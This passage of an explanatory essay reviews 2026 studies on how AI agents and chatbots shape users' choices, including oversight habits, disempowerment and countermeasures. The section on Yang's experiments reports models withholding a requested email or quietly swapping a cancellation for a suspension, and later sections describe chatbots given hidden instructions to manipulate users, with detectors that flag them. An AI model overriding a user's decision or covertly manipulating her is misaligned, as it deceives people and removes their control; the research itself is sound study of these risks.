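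The agent may well have saved time and prevented mistakes, since it can write correct code quickly and knows the standard methods. It could have done this and still settled most of the judgement calls. Cornelißen points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors won't find this influence, because neither option is an error. The reviewer would have to rerun the analysis with the options the analyst didn't choose. In the invented example, the programme's estimated effect would then fall from nearly 6% to about 2%, and the reviewer could ask the analyst why she had preferred the higher figure.

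## Who makes the decisions in everyday use

In the trial with analysts, the researchers randomly assigned what the agent favoured so they could measure the effect. Ordinary use has no random assignment, but AI companies keep records of millions of conversations. In 2026, Anthropic and several outside groups used these records to study how people divide decisions with Claude.

### Planning and execution

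Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

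A typical session had about four rounds. In each, the user wrote an instruction and the agent responded with a chain of actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Chains averaged about ten actions overall, about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Expert users set off more work with each instruction. The model rated users' expertise in the task at hand, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. By this standard, an accountant who has never programmed in Python can still be an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must enforce. A novice's instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts didn't necessarily give up more control, because 12 actions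 after a precise instruction may leave Claude less to decide than five after a vague one.

Experts also succeeded more often. Novices' sessions reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, but the expertise and success ratings came from the same transcripts. A user whose session goes badly may ask more confused questions and so look like a novice.

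The 70% figure can also overstate users' influence. If the agent argues for one of two approaches and the user types "yes, do that", the classifier may credit the user with the decision because the user had the last word. The analysts in the trial also had the last word, yet their choices mostly followed a coin flip.

### Who gets to play chess

Suppose a school secretary asks a coding agent to give out places in the after-school clubs. The chess club has 20 places, and 30 children have put it first. She makes the planning decisions when she tells the agent to give each child their first choice if there is room and their second choice if not, never to overfill a club, and to print a list for each one.

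The agent writes a script that works through the secretary's spreadsheet from top to bottom. The school keeps the spreadsheet in order of surname, so the chess places go to the first 20 children alphabetically. The ten who miss out have names like Singh, Taylor and Young. If the school runs the script again next term, the same children will come last again. The secretary would probably have preferred to draw lots, or to favour children who missed out last time, if she had realised there was a choice.

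The order in which a script reads its rows is about as clear a case of execution as there is, but here it determined which children play chess. The result passes any test she is likely to think of, since no club is too full and every child has one place. Someone counting decisions would credit her with the plan and the agent with dozens of technical details, including the row order.

Most execution decisions, unlike this one, are details few users care about, such as what the agent calls a variable or which command it uses to copy a file. People use agents so that they don't have to make these decisions. But the 80% of decisions that Claude made includes both the row order and the variable name, counted equally, so it doesn't measure how many of those decisions users would have wanted to make.

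### Approving and interrupting

Users can also keep control by watching the agent work. In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required them to approve each action by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%.

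Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that this was not simply automation complacency. They interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had changed how they supervised the agent. Instead of approving every step, they let it work and stepped in when something went wrong, which the company describes as a form of active monitoring.

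The extra interruptions are weak evidence of closer monitoring, however, because someone who approves every action can refuse at the next prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. Suppose people interrupted only in sessions without manual approval, and those sessions made up the same share of turns as of sessions. New users would then have interrupted in 25% of the turns they weren't approving (5 ÷ 0.20), and experienced users in 22.5% (9 ÷ 0.40). On those assumptions, experienced users watched no more closely than beginners, and interrupted more overall only because a larger share of their turns ran without approval. If people instead interrupted equally often in both kinds of session, experienced users did watch more closely. The two overall rates don't show which is closer to the truth. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't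 intervene much more often.

Users did not always interrupt Claude to correct a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the beginning.

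The users who kept approving commands by hand weren't necessarily more careful. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and warned that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic was justifying a switch to automated checks, which let the agent work longer without stopping. Users could also be right to approve that often, if 97% of the commands are harmless.

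Better evidence comes from giving people dangerous commands to review. Hyrax, a vendor's blog that relays Anthropic's figures, reports that people blocked roughly 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline resembles the one in the flight simulator, where people busy with other tasks stopped finding faults on the gauges. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may simply want something changed, but they have to read a plan to know that.

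People who turned off the approval prompts often gave up a check that they weren't really performing. Whether they were complacent depends on what they did instead. A user who reads the plan, lets the agent run and then inspects the result could be supervising better than one who clicks "approve" 60 times. Logs can show the clicks but not whether a user inspected the result in another window.

None of these habits would have helped the school secretary much. She would have seen a permission prompt to run a script and had no reason to refuse or interrupt. The agent could have asked her about the row order instead. When Claude stopped by itself in Anthropic's sample, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an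 agent can ask about the row order only if it recognizes that the order is a choice.

### What people bring to a chatbot

In spring 2026, Anthropic also let three outside groups use its data to study their own questions. They used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, a tool in which Claude reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it. The researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic says it could review their work for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy, but had no other say in the findings.

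The fullest results come from a Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It rated each task by whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much harm it could do. It classed 44% of tasks as consequential, meaning that a mistake would affect outsiders, be hard to undo or do serious harm. It classed another 12% as high-stakes, a share that rose to about 24% in legal and financial guidance.

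Those percentages leave out the 34% of conversations that had no actionable task, so consequential or high-stakes work made up about 37% of all conversations (0.56 × 0.66), not the "over half" given in Anthropic's summary.

Shao and her colleagues also rated how far the user directed the work. In 72% of conversations the human led and the AI assisted, and in 18.2% the AI worked with little or no human direction. That second share varied widely between tasks:

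| Task | AI worked with little or no human direction |
|---|---|
| Making a slide deck | 58.7% |
| Converting a document's format | 53.3% |
| Making a spreadsheet | 42.9% |
| All conversations | 18.2% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Troubleshooting consumer hardware | 4.2% |

The paper describes the tasks at the top as low-stakes, with errors that users can easily catch. This is truer of format conversion than of slides. Whoever makes a slide deck decides what to include and what to put first, and users can't spot a missing slide by looking at the others.

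Users may have less control over medical guidance than they appear to. A patient who asks ten questions about her symptoms is clearly leading the conversation, but the assistant still decides which possible causes to mention and how worrying to make them sound. The scale measures who leads the conversation, not whether she would have reached the same view of her symptoms with different answers.

Shao and colleagues also found that users typically stated a vague, high-level goal. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for everything at once, which earned the lowest score for breaking work into steps. A person can lead in this way and still leave most of the details to the assistant.

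Sometimes the assistant fills such a gap badly and the user notices. About half of the conversations contained some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42% of those, or about 21% of all conversations, an underspecified request had combined with a misreading by the model. This count excludes guesses whose results looked fine, as in the chess club, because they caused no friction.

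The share of users who mainly adapted Claude's output rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, then fell to 52% for high-stakes ones. The share who used the output unchanged fell from 21% on trivial tasks to 13% on high-stakes ones. But on high-stakes tasks, people also criticised the output less and more often just asked for explanations. The paper's results section interprets this as users scrutinising the answer before they rely on it, while its conclusion says human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Both could be true of different people. Someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may be checking it, or she may be relying on the assistant that wrote the clause to tell her whether it is safe to sign.

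Anthropic summarises the other two groups' results, which are only early ones. The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and were more positive when Claude was warm. It isn't clear which side was responding to the other. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that newer models seemed to save programmers more time. Saving time is one reason to leave choices to an agent, but METR's estimates don't show which choices people left to agents.

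### Handing over beliefs, judgements and actions

The Stanford group mostly studied tasks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which a user might lose touch with the facts or her own values. They call this "disempowerment" and divide it into three kinds. In reality distortion, the assistant leads the user towards false beliefs, for example by confirming her belief that the government is plotting against her. In value judgement distortion, she lets it decide what is right or wrong. In action distortion, she lets it make or carry out personal decisions that ought to depend on her values.

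The researchers usually couldn't know a user's real values, so they rated each conversation's potential for these outcomes, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. The figures come from 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations in one week of December 2025:

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
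|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for any given kind of distortion. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Software conversations also lower the average. They made up about 40% of the total, and fewer than 1% of them had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

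In one pattern of action distortion, users asked Claude what to write to a current or prospective romantic partner, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three to four hours before replying. Users seemed to send each message with little or no change, then came back for the next one. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

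Asking for help with a message isn't disempowering in itself, and the paper distinguishes deference from harm. Someone who can't find the words for an apology may get a draft that expresses her feelings better than she could. If she reads it and recognises what she meant, the assistant has helped her act on her values.

In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. The ratings came only from people who chose to give one, probably soon after reading the answer. A person who has just been told that her boyfriend is a narcissist may find that satisfying, and she can't yet know whether leaving him would be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues warn that training models on such ratings could make the problem worse, though they add that some people may want to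 defer to the AI.

The column for actual harm is a poor guide to unnoticed influence. It relies on expressions of regret, so it includes only people who realised that something had gone wrong and told Claude. Someone who sent the message, lost the friend and blamed the friend wouldn't appear in the table. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound for this reason. It may also explain why they found no cases of value judgement distortion, since a user who has adopted Claude's view of what she owes her mother will probably think of it as her own.

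### What a transcript can't show

None of these studies has a comparison group. A transcript shows what the assistant wrote and how the user replied, but not what the user would have done with a different answer. A company could measure how often a different answer changes users' choices, with little risk of harm, by randomly shuffling the order in which its assistant lists equally good options and counting how often users choose the first one.

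The classifications are uncertain as well, because a language model made them and researchers couldn't check them against the private conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to name a flaw in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The tool's prompts also encourage Claude to describe safety problems plainly, which can make groups of conversations sound worse than they are. Sharma and his colleagues reduced the first problem by including "none" among their ratings, but their vivid descriptions of users' behaviour could still make it sound worse than it was.

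Researchers can test a classifier on conversations that people have labelled, but such tests have been small or lenient. Shao and her colleagues tested each of their questions on ten public conversations. The model's answers matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote the questions until it got all ten right. Ten correct answers would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26% even on new conversations, and these had already been used to revise the questions. Sharma and his colleagues report that over 95% of their model's ratings on a four-level scale fell within one level of a human's. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

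Using Claude to judge Claude's work could also create a blind spot. An agent that reads a spreadsheet from top to bottom without comment presumably didn't treat the order as a choice. A similar model that later lists the "meaningful decisions" in the transcript may not treat it as one either, and the count would then omit it. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would be easy to test. Anthropic took some of its examples from a public collection of coding sessions, and researchers could ask experienced programmers, or another company's model, to list the decisions in those sessions.

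The samples also leave out a lot of work. The outside groups' data came only from consumer plans, so it included no conversations from companies' team or enterprise accounts. The Stanford sample also excluded agents such as Claude Code.

### Carrying out a decision already made

Logs are least informative when a user has made up her mind and the assistant does something slightly different. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested this with 360 people in an imaginary investment scenario. Each participant managed a $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest. Then the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

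Each participant was randomly assigned one of six scripted versions of the assistant's replies. In one, the assistant wrote the letter cancelling the investment. In three others, it first questioned or opposed the decision to cancel, and in a fifth, it asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view. In the sixth, it raised no objection but wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. The full letter appeared on the screen, but nothing marked the difference.

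| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned or opposed the decision (three versions) | 47–60% | 0% | 40–53% |
| Asked whether to give its view | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 12% | 75% | 13% |

Of the 60 people who received the substituted letter, 45 sent it. They could ask for changes, and anyone who pointed out that the letter should announce a withdrawal got a corrected one. On a seven-point scale, the group rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57, compared with 2.52 for people whose assistant had simply obeyed. The groups whose assistant had openly raised the matter gave ratings of 4.02 to 5.00.

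Many participants may not have cared much about the difference. Even when the assistant obeyed, 43% said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, compared with 70% of those given the substituted letter. Some of the 45 may therefore have read the letter and decided that suspending was better. The clearest cases are the 11 people who sent a suspension and then said they still wanted to cancel. Yang asked participants what they wanted only after they had sent the letter, so the experiment can't show how many had noticed the change. No real money was involved, and people giving up a real investment would probably have read more carefully.

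The other rows show the drawbacks of being open. Just asking participants whether they wanted to hear another view cut the share who sent a letter by about 28 percentage points. Some of the people who decided not to send one may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, but an assistant that asked this before every email would be tiresome.

Real models sometimes make such substitutions without being scripted to. In another test, Yang had six models discuss a simulated founder's worries about listing a company on the stock market. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote an email stating that decision only nine times. They withheld the email 45 times, and 36 times they wrote one that merely paused or delayed the listing. The behaviour varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in all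 15 of its attempts, and GPT-5.4 changed the decision in 13 of 15. Yang designed the conversation to create this conflict, so the rates don't apply to ordinary requests. A founder would notice a missing email but might send an altered one, and a log would show the task as completed.

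## What keeps users thinking for themselves

Anyone who read the substituted letter in Yang's experiment closely could have seen that it suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. But close reading takes time, and most letters an assistant writes contain no such discrepancy. Whether a user reads closely depends partly on what she expects to gain.

### When checking pays

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give before moving out. It reads her 40-page contract and answers "two months". If the contract actually requires three, she will pay an extra month's rent of €600. Checking the answer is worthwhile when:

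chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × loss from the error > cost of checking

Say the assistant gets 5% of such questions wrong. Rereading the contract takes the tenant 40 minutes, which she values at €20, and she would spot a wrong answer 80% of the time. Checking then saves her €24 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × €600), slightly more than it costs. Changing any one of these numbers can change the result:

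| Situation | Average saving | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | €24 | €20 | Yes |
| A wrong answer would cost her only €100 | €4 | €20 | No |
| She thinks the assistant errs 1% of the time | €4.80 | €20 | No |
| She finds legal language hard and would spot only 10% of errors | €3 | €20 | No |
| The assistant quotes the clause, so checking takes two minutes | €24 | €1 | Yes |

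A user has reason to engage when something is at stake, she has some doubt about the answer, she could recognise an error, and checking takes little time or effort. The first three multiply, so if one of them is zero, raising the others achieves nothing. A tenant who can't understand the contract at all gains nothing from rereading it, even if she could lose €6,000. The people writing with biased autocomplete and the e-book readers had a reason for doubt but not much to check against, which may be why warnings didn't protect the first group and "Sponsored" labels did so little for the second.

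A user's doubt depends on their beliefs, which may be wrong. In the third row, the assistant may still err 5% of the time, and if it does, the tenant skips a check worth making. The school secretary is an extreme case because she didn't know that the order of the rows was a choice. She therefore had no doubt about it, and her concern for the children couldn't help.

The formula needs adapting for the analysts studying the farming cooperative, because neither of their options was an error. For them, the relevant chance is that they would have preferred the other option if they had considered both, and the loss is how much better that option would have served the cooperative. Checking means working out the case for the other option. This takes a lot of work for someone new to farming, who has to think of the argument herself, whereas the tenant only has to find a clause.

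People rarely do this calculation, and how much they check also depends on habit and divided attention. The formula also leaves out what they learn by thinking. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which users retained knowledge only when they actively considered an AI's recommendations instead of just accepting them. The tenant might therefore benefit from reading her contract even if the assistant was right.

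### Stakes and confidence

Higher stakes seem to make people more careful, but often not careful enough. In the puzzle experiment, payment and feedback together cut the share of wrong answers people accepted from 80% to 58%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a trial of 6,474 people where up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. More than 60% did so even when the recommendation was high-stakes. Some of that advice was presumably good, so people may have thought it over before following it.

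Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues looked at doubt and ability in a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mostly involve handling information. According to the summary in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while confidence in their own abilities was associated with continued scrutiny. Both results fit the formula, since people who trust the AI expect few errors, while those who trust their own abilities expect to find any it makes.

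However, the survey relied on self-report, and a lawyer who considers herself skilled may also overestimate how carefully she reads AI drafts. Effort also isn't the same as quality, since an expert might spot a bad clause at a glance and report hardly any effort. Confidence in the AI could also be a result of checking rather than a cause, if people who check a lot and find few errors become more confident in it.

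A team at the MIT Media Lab tried to measure engagement more directly in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which some switched from ChatGPT to writing alone or the reverse. Critics objected to the small sample and to how the team analysed the recordings. Weaker connectivity while a machine does part of the task also doesn't show lasting harm, or whether the writer checked the machine's output.

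### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think before they see or accept the machine's answer. The best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues, dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Their designs delayed the AI's recommendation or made people commit to their own judgement before seeing it. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, these designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the recommendation did.

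A user who has worked out her own answer has already done most of the work of checking the AI's. Comparing the two takes seconds, and a mismatch gives her a reason for doubt.

Later results have been less consistent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations, particularly on participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people give language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing may have worsened automation bias.

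Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite two background studies of forcing, both about single decisions. A conversation with a chatbot can contain dozens of decisions, so they tested forcing in longer chats. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate the user in ten of its 28 replies, for example by flattering her before making a suggestion or by claiming to remember the smell of the bread.

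Some participants read a briefing on these tactics first, and half of them also had to write an example. For others, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate language model detected manipulation, named the suspected tactic, and asked the user to reconsider. Half of this second group could dismiss the warning, while the rest had to write a reply before continuing.

| Help given | Followed the manipulative recommendations |
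|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing, and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss produced a statistically significant improvement over no help, although the researchers had predicted that the one that required a reply would work best.

The compulsory reply may not have made the warning worse. Each group had only 30 people, so the difference between the two kinds of warning could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 point in favour of the compulsory reply to 20 points against it. If the compulsory reply did do harm, interruption is a likely reason. Judging by the detector's error rates, the dog barked about 13 times in 28 replies, so these participants had to reply to it about 13 times while planning a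 holiday. The researchers set no minimum length, so "ok" was enough to continue.

None of the measures helped people identify manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, yet 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Those who could dismiss the warnings flagged hardly more messages than those who had no help, although they followed fewer of the recommendations. The warnings may have made them reconsider the decision without convincing them that they had been manipulated. They may also have rejected recommendations simply because the dog seemed to disapprove.

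### Questioning an agent's plan

An agent can show the user its plan before it starts a task, so that she can catch a bad choice early. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing steps help people examine such plans. Each of their 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, for tasks such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps.

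One group had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed about the task. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

According to the abstract, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The group given that question missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the group that considered a failed step, which missed the most. But no forcing step differed significantly from clicking "Proceed", so the comparison shows that one question worked better than another but doesn't show that either worked better than having no question.

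A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, the people who considered assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback, although their raw accuracy was the highest of any group. People also did better on the plans with errors, although their raw accuracy on those plans was lower. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. In that case, the people who considered assumptions would have done better than the control group.

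The question is promising for choices that users don't know about. If the school secretary's agent had listed "fill each club by going down the spreadsheet" as a step, asking what that step assumed might have led her to notice the alphabetical order, though asking what would happen if the step failed probably wouldn't have. But neither question would help if the plan said only "assign places", because it wouldn't mention the row order.

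### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation meant to help people judge an AI's answer can instead make a wrong answer more convincing. *Who Does What?* warns that users may accept a language model's wrong predictions if they believe its explanation faithfully describes how the model reached them.

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that explanations help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. In their five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Following a route drawn through a hard maze, for example, is much easier than finding one.

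The tenant's quoted clause works the same way because it shows her the evidence. A paragraph on why two months is a typical notice period would also explain the answer, but she would still have to read the contract to check whether it was true. An assistant can write such a paragraph just as fluently for a wrong answer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a version of this for language models, in which breaking a data analysis into editable goals and assumptions made it easier for users to check and redirect the output. For the farming cooperative, such a display might have included the line "productivity = yield per hectare". An analyst who saw that line would know she could change it, but she would still have to think of a reason to do so.

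The Paris trip shows that making advice easy to check isn't enough if people don't doubt it. The chatbot described one hotel as "a boutique gem" and gave the other a single plain sentence, even though the first had a lower Google rating and a higher price. Both hotels were real, and participants could look them up through a link. Still, 15 of the 30 people with no help chose the worse hotel, compared with four of the 30 who got a warning they could dismiss. The groups were small and the hotel was one choice among several, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the formula predicts such a difference when a warning adds doubt to a decision that people can check in a minute.

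### Exposing manipulative tactics

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed warning. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions.

About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve, and explained how it could be affecting the reader.

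Participants rated how true they thought a statement about the topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, and those with the tags moved 3.3 points. The difference was about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 16.

The researchers didn't test the parts of the interface separately, so it's unclear which of them helped. The opening notice alone might account for most of the effect. Participants who had just read that the chatbot was pushing a particular view may also have been reluctant to report moving towards it. But they didn't become less sure of themselves in general, since confidence in their own ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups.

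Learning about the manipulation during the chat seems to have affected people more than learning about it afterwards. When the researchers told everyone about the hidden goal at the end, people who had used the ordinary window lowered their opinion of the advice, but still rated it more favourably than those who had seen the tags. Similarly, telling people about a biased writing assistant after they had finished their essays didn't undo its effect.

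Even with the tags visible, participants offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. More often, they questioned its reasoning or explained why its advice didn't suit them.

The main obstacle to using this interface in a real product is that the tags came from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, it had to output the tactic it would use, and the interface displayed that plan, which a manipulative company wouldn't supply. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels agreed with people's barely more than chance. The two people who labelled the same replies agreed only moderately with each other.

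The dog's detector did much better, matching the script on about 80% of replies. But it only had to recognise five tactics, some blatant, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtle because people in a pilot study had seen through a cruder version without help.

Even a perfect detector of manipulative phrases would have found little to highlight in the analysts' conversations, because their agent made honest arguments for yield per hectare. It would have been more useful for the agent to disclose that it was arguing for one of two reasonable options, and to name the other.

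### Feeling influenced and moving anyway

Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, published in September 2026, partly recognised an assistant's influence without being warned about it, but it still swayed them. In the study, 240 people with stock market experience each ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed the ranking with an assistant running on GPT-5.4, and then ranked the companies again.

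The researchers assigned the assistant one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age, income and values. For example, it might say "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Separately, it matched its style to the personality of half of the participants.

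| | Arguments not personalised | Arguments personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Share of the initial distance to the assistant's ranking that they closed, on average | 37% | 56% |
| Felt influenced (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

The second row is the average movement towards the assistant's ranking divided by the average distance at the start. Participants started about as far from the assistant's ranking as random guesses would be, so reshuffling their rankings at random wouldn't have moved them closer to it on average. Matching the assistant's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

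The paper concludes that recognising influence isn't the same as resisting it. That is true, but these participants may not have wanted to resist. All three companies were reasonable investments, and a person may be glad to change her mind after hearing an argument that seems relevant to her life. If so, the participants who reported more influence were reporting accurately.

Still, the personal details were a poor reason for a participant to change her mind. Her age and income can bear on which shares suit her, but the assistant would have used the same details to argue for the opposite order if the researchers had assigned it. She needed to know that to discount the argument properly, and she couldn't have learned it from feeling influenced.

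Expertise may have helped a little. Among self-described beginner or intermediate investors, 52% changed their ranking, compared with 39% of self-described advanced or expert investors. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Asking for the user's view first

After their trial with analysts, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggested two remedies. An agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own, or it could argue for each option. The trial didn't compare agents that did this with agents that didn't.

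Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple form of asking users first by having them commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. This helped, but their machine only displayed a recommendation, whereas a language model can read the user's answer and argue against it.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, all the participants ranked the companies and explained their reasons before the conversation, yet 47% changed their ranking afterwards. The assistant had those reasons and was instructed to begin with the main risk of the participant's favourite company if it ranked that company lower. According to the paper, knowing a user's starting position can make an AI more persuasive. Because every participant ranked the companies beforehand, the experiment can't show how many more would have followed the assistant if they hadn't. In the analysts' trial, taking a position first seemed to protect people only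 slightly.

Asking the user first could also lead an agent to agree with whatever she expects. The agent could avoid this by writing down its own recommendation before it reads hers, then showing her both. If they differed, she would know there was a choice to make.

### Arguing both sides

Giving the case for each option would address the weakness that Herdağdelen and colleagues saw in their trial, where the agent usually argued for only one. It would also make checking much easier, because the analyst wouldn't have to come up with the argument for yield per operating cost. Users seldom ask for this. Smith and colleagues found that only 5.5% of messages requested another perspective, even among people whose interface flagged manipulation.

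But an assistant can mention both sides and still push one. The assistant that discussed drug companies had instructions to concede a strength of the second-ranked company and then defend the first, an established persuasive technique. Participants moved towards the assistant's ranking even though they also had a card for each company with one written argument for investing in it and one against. A fair assistant would need to make the best case for each option and leave out the rebuttal.

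Such an agent would still choose which options to argue for. If it had argued eloquently for both the Harbour and the Station, the traveller would have learned nothing about the Garden.

None of these experiments compares an agent that argues for one option with an agent that argues equally for both. Researchers could make this comparison by repeating the analysts' trial with a second group, whose agents would present both arguments in an order decided by a coin flip. When the agent argued for only one option, the coin flip that picked the option moved choices by 72 percentage points. If the order of two equal arguments moved choices by only 10 or 20 percentage points, presenting both would have removed most of the agent's influence.

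### Time, annoyance and rejected good advice

Every remedy that makes people think takes time, and most questions aren't worth much of it. Suppose the tenant asks her assistant 100 questions a month. Two matter as much as the notice period, and a wrong answer to any of the other 98 would cost her €2. The assistant is wrong 5% of the time. Checking an answer takes two minutes, which costs her €1, and catches 80% of errors. Checking the two important answers gains her €46 after costs. But each of the other checks saves her only 8 cents on average, so together they lose her about €90. An assistant that forced her to check everything would therefore leave her €44 worse off than one that never made her check.

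If only two of 100 questions matter, an assistant could interrupt the user for just those two. *Who Does What?* cites a proposal for "selective frictions" of this kind. The assistant would have to know which two they were, though. If it guessed badly and interrupted her for all 100, she might soon click through the important ones as well, as people reviewing a coding agent's commands did after 50 or more prompts.

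Users also dislike the designs that help them most. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the forcing steps that reduced over-reliance most in Buçinca and colleagues' study got the worst ratings. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, participants considered the question about a failed step more helpful, although people who answered it missed the most errors. The study found no measurable difference in workload. A company that chose between the two questions by asking its users would therefore pick the less effective one.

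Smith and colleagues reduced the annoyance by making most of their interface optional. In their pilot study, a permanent panel listed every tactic the chatbot had used, but people found it overwhelming and rarely opened it. The final version interrupted users once, then let them click on the tags to learn more.

These warnings might also lead people to reject good advice, but it is harder to say how much. Every participant in that experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so distrust was always the right response. In the Paris experiment, the figures for following recommendations cover only manipulative ones. In either study, a warning that made people reject all advice would have looked completely successful.

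False alarms would probably be more common in ordinary use. The dog barked at about 87% of the replies that the script made manipulative and about 23% of the others. More than a third of the replies were manipulative, so roughly two-thirds of the barks were correct. If only one reply in 20 were manipulative, about one bark in six would be correct. Users would then have good reason to ignore the dog, and they would miss its correct warnings.

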